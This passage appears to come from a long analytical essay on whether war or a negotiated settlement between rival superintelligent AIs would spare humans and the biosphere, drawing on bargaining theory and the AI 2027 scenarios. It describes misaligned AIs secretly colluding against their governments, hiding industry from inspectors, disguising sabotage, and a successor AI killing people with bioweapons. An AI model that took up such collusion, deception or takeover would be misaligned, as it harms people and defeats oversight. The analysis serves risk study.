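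Bombing in the 1991 Gulf War destroyed most of Iraq's electricity supply, which stopped water treatment and sewage pumps. Daponte (1993), in *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath*, estimated that the war directly killed about 3,500 Iraqi civilians, while poor health conditions afterwards killed about 111,000 people. These numbers are uncertain, because trade sanctions and a failed uprising also worsened conditions, and later researchers have cast doubt on some figures for Iraqi child deaths in the 1990s. But even if Daponte's second number is ten times too high, the aftermath would still have killed about three times as many civilians as the attacks themselves. Iraq was also better off than most countries might be after a worldwide war, because its engineers restored much of the grid within months and it could receive aid from abroad.

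Wildlife often suffers in wars, too. Daskin and Pringle (2018), in *Warfare and wildlife declines in Africa's protected areas*, studied populations of large plant-eating mammals between 1946 and 2010. The frequency of conflict predicted their decline better than any other factor tested. Populations were stable in peacetime, but even one year of conflict every few decades was enough to make them decline. War usually harms these animals indirectly, when soldiers and hungry civilians hunt them and rangers stop protecting them.

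But populations rarely disappeared, and many can recover. In Mozambique's Gorongosa National Park, a civil war that ended in 1992 killed more than 90% of the large herbivores. By 2018 their total weight had returned to about 95% of its pre-war level (Stalmans et al., 2019, *War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations in Gorongosa National Park*). The mix of species had changed greatly, with far more waterbuck (a kind of antelope) and fewer elephants and buffalo.

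The Korean demilitarised zone, a four-kilometre-wide strip that has separated North and South Korea since 1953, shows what can happen when people stay away for much longer. Surveys by South Korea's National Institute of Ecology have recorded nearly 6,000 species in and around it, including more than a third of the country's endangered ones.

If AIs killed people in a war and then left the land alone, forests and grasslands could spread over abandoned farms, as they have in parts of Korea. But when Gorongosa's wildlife recovered, the park still had its soil, rainfall and rivers, and conservationists brought in some animals from elsewhere. The Korean zone has stayed wild because neither army lets anyone build there, and it covers only about half a percent of the peninsula. A victorious AI that wanted more computers would have no reason to leave the land empty. What the winner builds afterwards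 may therefore matter more to wildlife than how long the war lasted.

### Whether two AIs would hold back

Even a long war might spare most people if both AIs avoided the worst weapons and targets. Goldstein treats this as a problem of coordination, with these payoffs for each side:

| | Rival limits the war | Rival fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

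Each AI does best if both limit their attacks, and worst if it alone does. With these numbers, an AI should limit its attacks only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Each side therefore needs some idea of where the other will stop. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that people can often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out. Schelling called this a focal point. For example, players who win a prize if they all name the same positive number tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons are both focal points. "Use a few small nuclear weapons" is a much worse limit than "use none", because neither side can tell how many is a few.

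Schelling thought that limits on war often need symmetry as well. A country that bombs its enemy's cities can expect the enemy to bomb its cities in return. Goldstein argues that AIs and humans would lack this symmetry. AIs might run in data centres inside human cities, so people couldn't attack them without killing many civilians.

Two AIs would be much more alike. Both would have chips, power plants and copies of themselves, and each could answer an attack in kind. They could also talk, so they would have less need to guess. If they had learned from similar collections of human writing, both would know the limits on war that people have tried. Goldstein's argument about missing symmetry therefore gives little reason to think that two AIs couldn't limit a war.

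Superintelligent AIs that agreed to limit a war might choose limits that don't protect people. They might agree to spare chip factories, because both would want to use them later. A ban on biological weapons would not protect the AIs in the same way, but they might still accept one if both depended on human workers or cared about people a little.

In the Korean War, one of Goldstein's examples, China and the United States confined their fighting to Korea. That limit protected both countries and may have prevented a much larger war, but the fighting still killed at least two million people, most of them Koreans. In a limited war between AIs, people could be in the Koreans' position, living where two outside powers had agreed to fight.

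Other limits might protect people by accident. An AI that ran on solar power would have reason to keep soot out of the sky. A ban on nuclear attacks would be easy to check because nobody can hide a nuclear explosion. Bans on attacking power grids or releasing diseases would be harder to enforce, since an AI could disguise sabotage as an equipment failure, and a secretly released disease might look natural.

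The AIs would also have to prefer a limited war. In Goldstein's table, an AI that fights a total war against a restrained rival gets a payoff of 0.3, less than the 0.4 it would get by holding back. If breaking the limit would win the war, that 0.3 might become 0.5. Each AI would then do better by fighting a total war, whatever its rival did. The limits that would protect people are most likely to fail in this way when the rival depends on people. If the newcomer can't survive without the city's power station, the leader would give up its best chance of victory by agreeing to spare the station.

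A short war is usually not a limited one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as something that permanently disempowers its victim, so in their model a quick victory always comes from total war. A side that expects permanent defeat has little to lose by breaking the rules. By contrast, a side fighting for better settlement terms has a reason to leave its enemy something to lose, but such a war might take longer.

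A reader of Goldstein's summary objected that neither humans nor AIs would act as a single party. An agreement to limit a war would do little if some of the fighters never accepted it. A superintelligence could probably control its own copies better than a government controls an army, but it might have much less control over human states that it had tricked or bribed into fighting.

Goldstein suggests creating focal points deliberately. One idea, from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a list in advance of what would be destroyed in response to each attack, so that an attack on a particular city would lead to the loss of a particular group of computers. Another is to give AIs territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. If two AIs kept their data centres and power plants there, they could fight with far less danger to cities. But this would work only if they relied on the territory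 for most of their power, and an AI in a race would probably want resources from everywhere else too.

### Damage from the build-up

Preparing for a war could do more harm than fighting it. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case, the leader prepares for 30 days before attacking. If industry doubles once a month, both AIs would be only about twice their starting size by then. They might have taken electricity and machinery from people, but they would be far from overheating the planet.

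The danger would be greater if both AIs completed their defences and neither dared to attack. An armed peace could last for years, and each side would have reason to keep building in case the other got ahead. If an industry powered by fusion or fission doubled every month for ten months, its waste heat would eventually make much of the land too hot for people. A two-day war at that point would add little to the damage.

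Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend measures such as better defences and heavier penalties for a failed attack. These would make war less likely, which would be good for people in the short run, but they might also replace a quick war with a long arms race. An AI could use that time to build its own power supply and then destroy the public grid without hurting itself.

The Cold War is a partly reassuring precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but they tested hundreds of nuclear weapons in the open air. American health agencies later estimated that worldwide fallout from such tests would cause roughly 11,000 extra cancer deaths in the United States. That toll is serious, but a nuclear war would have killed thousands of times as many people. The comparison may not hold for AIs, because the superpowers' economies took decades to double. If two AIs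 could double their industry every few weeks, even a peaceful arms race would have to stop within months to keep the Earth livable.

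## Would a quick settlement spare people and the biosphere?

A peace deal between two AIs would prevent deaths from fighting, but people could still die because of its terms. In the example of the two companies' systems, suppose the leader and the newcomer settle their dispute over the power station by each taking half of its output. The city of two million would then lose its electricity even though nobody attacked the station.

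### Harm to people outside the bargain

Fearon's bargaining model includes only the two sides' own losses, so the range of deals both would accept is the same whether the war would kill two million bystanders or none.

Suppose two equal AIs would each lose 5 in a war over a prize worth 100, and one of them would give up another 1 to save those bystanders. That AI would then lose 6 in a war, so the smallest share it will accept falls from 45 to 44. The range of acceptable deals grows from 10 points to 11, which does little to prevent a war. But the same slight concern could greatly affect the terms of a peace, because AIs that have stopped competing can protect people while giving up much less.

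People's property might even make a deal easier to reach, because each AI could let the other take farmland and mines that belong to people without giving up anything of its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses this kind of problem as collusion, which generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. In a cartel, for example, rival companies stop competing on price, and their customers pay more.

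An AI would take harm to people into account only if it needed them, expected a reward for sparing them or cared about them.

Need would probably be temporary, since both AIs would be happy to drop any clause that protected people once robots could do the work.

Rewards would work best before a takeover. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that developers offer a misaligned AI money to spend on anything harmless, in return for help such as showing how dangerous it is. Most of the money would stay in escrow until society was stable enough to judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Such a deal could appeal to an AI that doubted it could seize power. After a takeover, the AIs could take whatever people offered them, so the reward would have to come from someone else, such as aliens they expected to meet.

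If AIs neither need people nor expect a reward for sparing them, people's survival depends on whether the AIs care about them. How much the AIs would have to care depends on whether their rivals slow down too.

### How a treaty lowers the price

In an open race with a one-week doubling time, a three-day pause reduces an AI's share from 50% to about 43%. The AI should pause only if it values human survival more than the 7.4 percentage points it would lose.

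Even that assumes the pause works. If its rival keeps building at full speed, people may die anyway. Let *v* be the value the AI places on human survival, as a fraction of all resources, *s* the chance that its pause saves people, and *d* the share it loses. Pausing is worthwhile only if:

*v* × *s* > *d*

A treaty that slows both sides equally avoids most of this loss, because neither falls behind. The delay itself still loses some resources, but Redwood Research and Christiano both estimate that even a month's delay would lose no more than about a billionth of all resources.

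| What the AI does | What it loses | How much it must value human survival |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses alone for three days, and this is certain to save people | 7.4% of all resources | More than 7.4% of all resources |
| Pauses alone for three days, with a 10% chance of saving people | 7.4% | More than 74% |
| Slows down with its rival for a month, and this is certain to save people | At most about a billionth | More than about a billionth |

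The amount an AI must care about people to save them falls by a factor of more than 70 million from the first row to the last. An AI that cared only slightly would let people die in a race but save them under a treaty.

A settlement can spare people even if only one of the AIs cares about them. Suppose one would give up a millionth of all resources to keep people alive and the other would give up nothing. The indifferent AI loses at most a billionth by slowing down, so the first can offer it two billionths. Both are then better off than if they had let people die. The indifferent AI might demand more, but even at half a millionth, both would still gain from agreeing.

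### What the treaty would need

The treaty would have to limit industrial growth on Earth in a way each side could check. Most work on verification is about limiting AI research, which is easier in one respect. AI 2027, a scenario about a race to superintelligence between the United States and China that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, notes that a country that hid 5% of its computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, so a little cheating might be tolerable for a while.

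Industry that copies itself is different, because a small hidden part can grow as fast as a large one. Suppose two equal AIs freeze their industries and one secretly keeps 1.5% of its factories growing. After a little over six doublings, the hidden part is as large as the other AI's whole industry. That takes about six years if industry doubles every year, or about six weeks if it doubles every week.

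Heat would help the inspectors find hidden factories. Even an underground factory has to shed the energy it uses as heat, which satellites can measure. An industry large enough to warm the planet noticeably would be impossible to conceal. But a much smaller one might stay hidden and still threaten the rival, whose fear of it could restart the race.

A treaty about AI might also do nothing for the climate. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the 2026 follow-up from Kokotajlo's team, describes how a deal between the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. The American government could audit sites holding at least 98.5% of China's chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. But the economy would still roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If energy use grew at the same rate, it would rise a thousandfold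 in ten years, enough to make much of the land too hot for people. Energy use can grow more slowly than output, and under this plan people would still be in charge and could stop the growth. Two AIs that copied the plan but didn't care about the climate would have no reason to stop it.

A rival outside the treaty could also ruin it. Suppose two AIs stop growing while a third, with an industry 1% as large as theirs combined, keeps doubling every week. The third would have 16% of all industry after 30 days and 79% after 60. The signatories would have to bring it into the treaty early or attack it. People could create such a rival by building another superintelligence, which is one reason Soares expects an indifferent AI to kill people.

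The terms would also have to survive changes in power. The AIs in AI 2027 manage this with a value handshake, in which they jointly design a successor that will enforce their treaty, then gradually replace themselves with it on both sides. If one side cheats when 30% of the machines are running the successor, it has to fight 30% of its own machines as well as all of its rival's. If the two sides began as equals, the cheater controls 35% of all the machines. Once 60% are running the successor, a cheater controls only 20%. The treaty is weakest at the beginning, when an AI could still break it and fight on almost equal terms.

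Even an unbreakable treaty will protect people only if its terms require it. If neither AI cares about people and both need human engineers only for now, they can design a successor that will abandon people once the engineers are no longer useful.

### What a little concern can buy

"Sparing humanity" could mean several things, and Greenblatt estimates that some would be much cheaper than others.

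| What the AIs preserve | Estimated cost, as a fraction of all resources | What happens to the biosphere |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Earth | Probably less than a billionth | It survives |
| Living people in shelters | Less than preserving the Earth | The AIs can destroy it |
| Uploads, which are computer simulations of people's brains | Perhaps a trillionth, or even less | The AIs can destroy it |

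If preserving the Earth took a billionth of an AI's resources, an AI willing to give up only a hundredth of that would let the biosphere die, but it could still upload everyone. A settlement might therefore save humanity but almost no other life. The outcome would depend partly on what the AI cared about. An AI that wanted people to get what they want would probably preserve the Earth, because most people want to live there, while one that only wanted humans to exist could choose the shelters instead.

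An AI might also shelter very few people. Growing one person's food under electric lamps might take about 10 kilowatts, so feeding eight billion people that way would take 80 terawatts, four times the world's present energy use. An AI with ten times today's energy would have to spend 40% of it on feeding them. A shelter for a million people would need only 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. In a race, an AI with a slight preference for preventing extinction might build the small shelter and leave everyone else outside.

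By the time the AI had a thousand times today's energy, feeding all eight billion people would take only 0.4% of it. But crops would probably have failed by then, so the AI would have to start building shelters much earlier, when it had the least energy to spare. A treaty would help with this too, by giving the AIs time to build shelters for everyone.

Uploading uses the fewest resources of any option and is the most disputed. Greenblatt counts it as survival only for people who agree to it. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepted that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but that would hardly reassure most people who want to know whether they will live.

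### The case that AIs would leave people out

Kokotajlo compares rival AIs to the European colonial powers, which fought one another constantly yet divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves fairly peacefully. He made the comparison in a forum comment and repeated it in *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, where he argued that AIs could fight each other furiously and still agree to exclude people from any deal. He also gave the conquistadors as an example in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*.

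He was arguing against the economist Robin Hanson's more hopeful view, which Wei Dai quotes in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees may have few useful skills, so they mainly need neighbours who obey the law and respect their property. If AIs need property law to keep the peace among themselves, the same law might protect people. Dai replies that AIs that can merge won't need laws to keep the peace. Kokotajlo adds that a Native American would have been "disastrously wrong" to trust in the laws that kept peace among Europeans.

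People might be unable to join the negotiations. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives the example of two criminals who agree to claim they were at a café. If they know each other well enough, each can guess what the other will claim to have eaten, so they don't need to discuss it. If they know each other even better, they don't need to discuss the café either. Two superintelligences might reach a whole settlement this way, and people couldn't take part because they can't predict a superintelligence well enough.

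One of the two endings of AI 2027 shows how such a deal could go. By 2028 the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, and they secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each encourages its own government to build more weapons. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty that would replace them with Consensus-1, a new AI supposedly devoted to the good of both countries. People celebrate, but Consensus-1 actually serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it.

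In the AI 2027 scenario, life gets better for a while, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. Robots and factories fill their special zones and large parts of the ocean, then spread over prairies and icecaps. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills people with biological weapons because they are in the way. It keeps scans of their brains and the genomes of animals and plants. A footnote says that "arguably" only a few people died. By Greenblatt's definition nearly everyone died, because nobody agreed to be kept only as a brain scan.

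These deaths are deliberate rather than collateral, and no AI fights another. Consensus-1 even waits unusually long before it attacks. People die because the AIs that designed Consensus-1 hardly care about them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose that assumption for the story, and they say it is also quite plausible that such an AI would care about people to some extent. So the scenario illustrates well why peace between AIs isn't enough to protect people, but it isn't evidence about how often AIs would be so indifferent.

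### How well the colonial comparison holds

Great powers have made peace at other people's expense. When Britain ended its war with the American colonists in 1783, it gave the United States the land between the Appalachians and the Mississippi. Much of that land belonged to Native nations, some of which had fought for Britain, but the treaty didn't mention them. In 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments, none of them African, met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa.

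The Berlin agreement also shows that such a peace may not last. It included a way to keep the Congo basin neutral in wartime, but in 1914 the European powers took their war to Africa anyway. Around 100,000 African porters died working for the British army alone. So the colonial comparison supports the fear that people could be harmed first by a settlement and later by a war.

Allies sometimes did better. The city-state of Tlaxcala helped Cortés destroy the Aztec capital with a mostly native army, and it kept its own local government and some privileges for centuries under Spanish rule. But epidemics killed most of its people, as they did across the Americas. The Spanish couldn't have stopped those diseases, whereas a superintelligence would have far more control over what it did to people.

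The comparison is weakest as a prediction of extinction, because most colonised peoples survived. In much of Africa and Asia, the colonisers wanted workers, taxes and trade, so they needed the inhabitants alive. Where settlers mainly wanted the land, as in much of Australia and North America, the original inhabitants usually fared far worse. AIs with enough robots would be more like the settlers, because they would want land and energy rather than human labour.

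Kokotajlo also points out that colonised peoples could learn the colonisers' methods and catch up, but humans may never be able to keep up with superintelligences. To allow for this, he imagines an island called Atlantis whose people may use European technology but believe it is a sin to understand it. They invite Europeans in as servants and craftsmen. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. He thinks the islanders would lose control long before then.

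Someone in the same discussion had objected that AIs, unlike the humans who came to dominate horses, would start out inside the society of those they might displace, each with a human owner and a job. Kokotajlo answered that building the AIs gives people a huge advantage only if they use it to give the AIs the right goals or to limit what the AIs can do. If the AIs have already taken over, people have lost that advantage. The objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that AIs would take over than to doubt that a takeover would lead to a bad settlement.

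In one important respect, colonial history may make people's prospects look too bleak. Protecting colonised peoples would have meant giving up land and labour that the colonisers badly wanted. AIs with the rest of the universe to expand into would give up perhaps a billionth of their resources by leaving the Earth alone. Europeans who cared only a little about the people they ruled often did nothing for them, but no colonial power could have protected a whole continent by giving up so little.

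### If one signatory cares about people

In the other ending of AI 2027, a very similar deal has the opposite result. The American AI now wants what its makers intended, while the Chinese AI is still misaligned and secretly offers to betray its own government. The Chinese AI wants computers and research and doesn't much care what happens to the Earth, so the American AI gets control of the Earth and most of the resources in space, and the Chinese AI gets the rest of space. They build a successor to enforce the deal, and people go on to settle the solar system.

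In both endings, the AIs avoid a war by building a joint successor. People survive in only one ending, because it is the only one in which an AI negotiates on their behalf.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario written with Kokotajlo's team, describes a harder negotiation. Two misaligned AIs have gained control of weapons in several countries. They offer to leave the Earth to a third AI, which serves the United States and its allies, in return for 75% of the rest of the universe. The third AI accepts, although it would probably win a war. Weeks earlier, the misaligned AIs had estimated their own chance of taking over at 10%.

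In Fearon's model, a side with a 90% chance of winning would accept 25% of the prize only if it thought the harm it would suffer from war was equivalent to losing at least 65% of the prize. The AI in the scenario accepts because it wants to avoid a war that would kill so many people and because it would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything. Its rivals know this and demand more. An AI that cares about people can therefore expect to get a smaller share, since anyone who can hurt them can use that threat in bargaining. But a quarter of the universe is hundreds of millions of times more than the AI needs to protect the Earth.

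This peace is fragile and requires drastic measures. For the first few months, countries must shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI, and the AIs need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only their joint successor. Governments also carry out mass surveillance to look for hidden data centres and biological weapons. The scenario's lead author thinks the deal could just as plausibly collapse into a world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model.

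An AI wouldn't need to be strong to keep people alive. With only 1% of all resources, it would have ten million times the billionth needed. But it would need to be strong enough to get into the negotiations, because its rivals might prefer to destroy a weak AI and divide its share.

The more AIs take part in a settlement, the more likely it is that at least one cares about people. If each of two AIs had an independent 85% chance of caring slightly, as Greenblatt guesses, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did. If each had only a 10% chance, as one of his more sceptical readers thinks, the chance that at least one did would be 19%. The gain would be smaller if developers trained the two AIs in similar ways, because whatever stopped one from caring might also stop the other. A second AI could also want something that conflicts with protecting the Earth, such as turning this planet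 into a data centre. The AI that cared about people would then have to offer it far more than a billionth to give that up.
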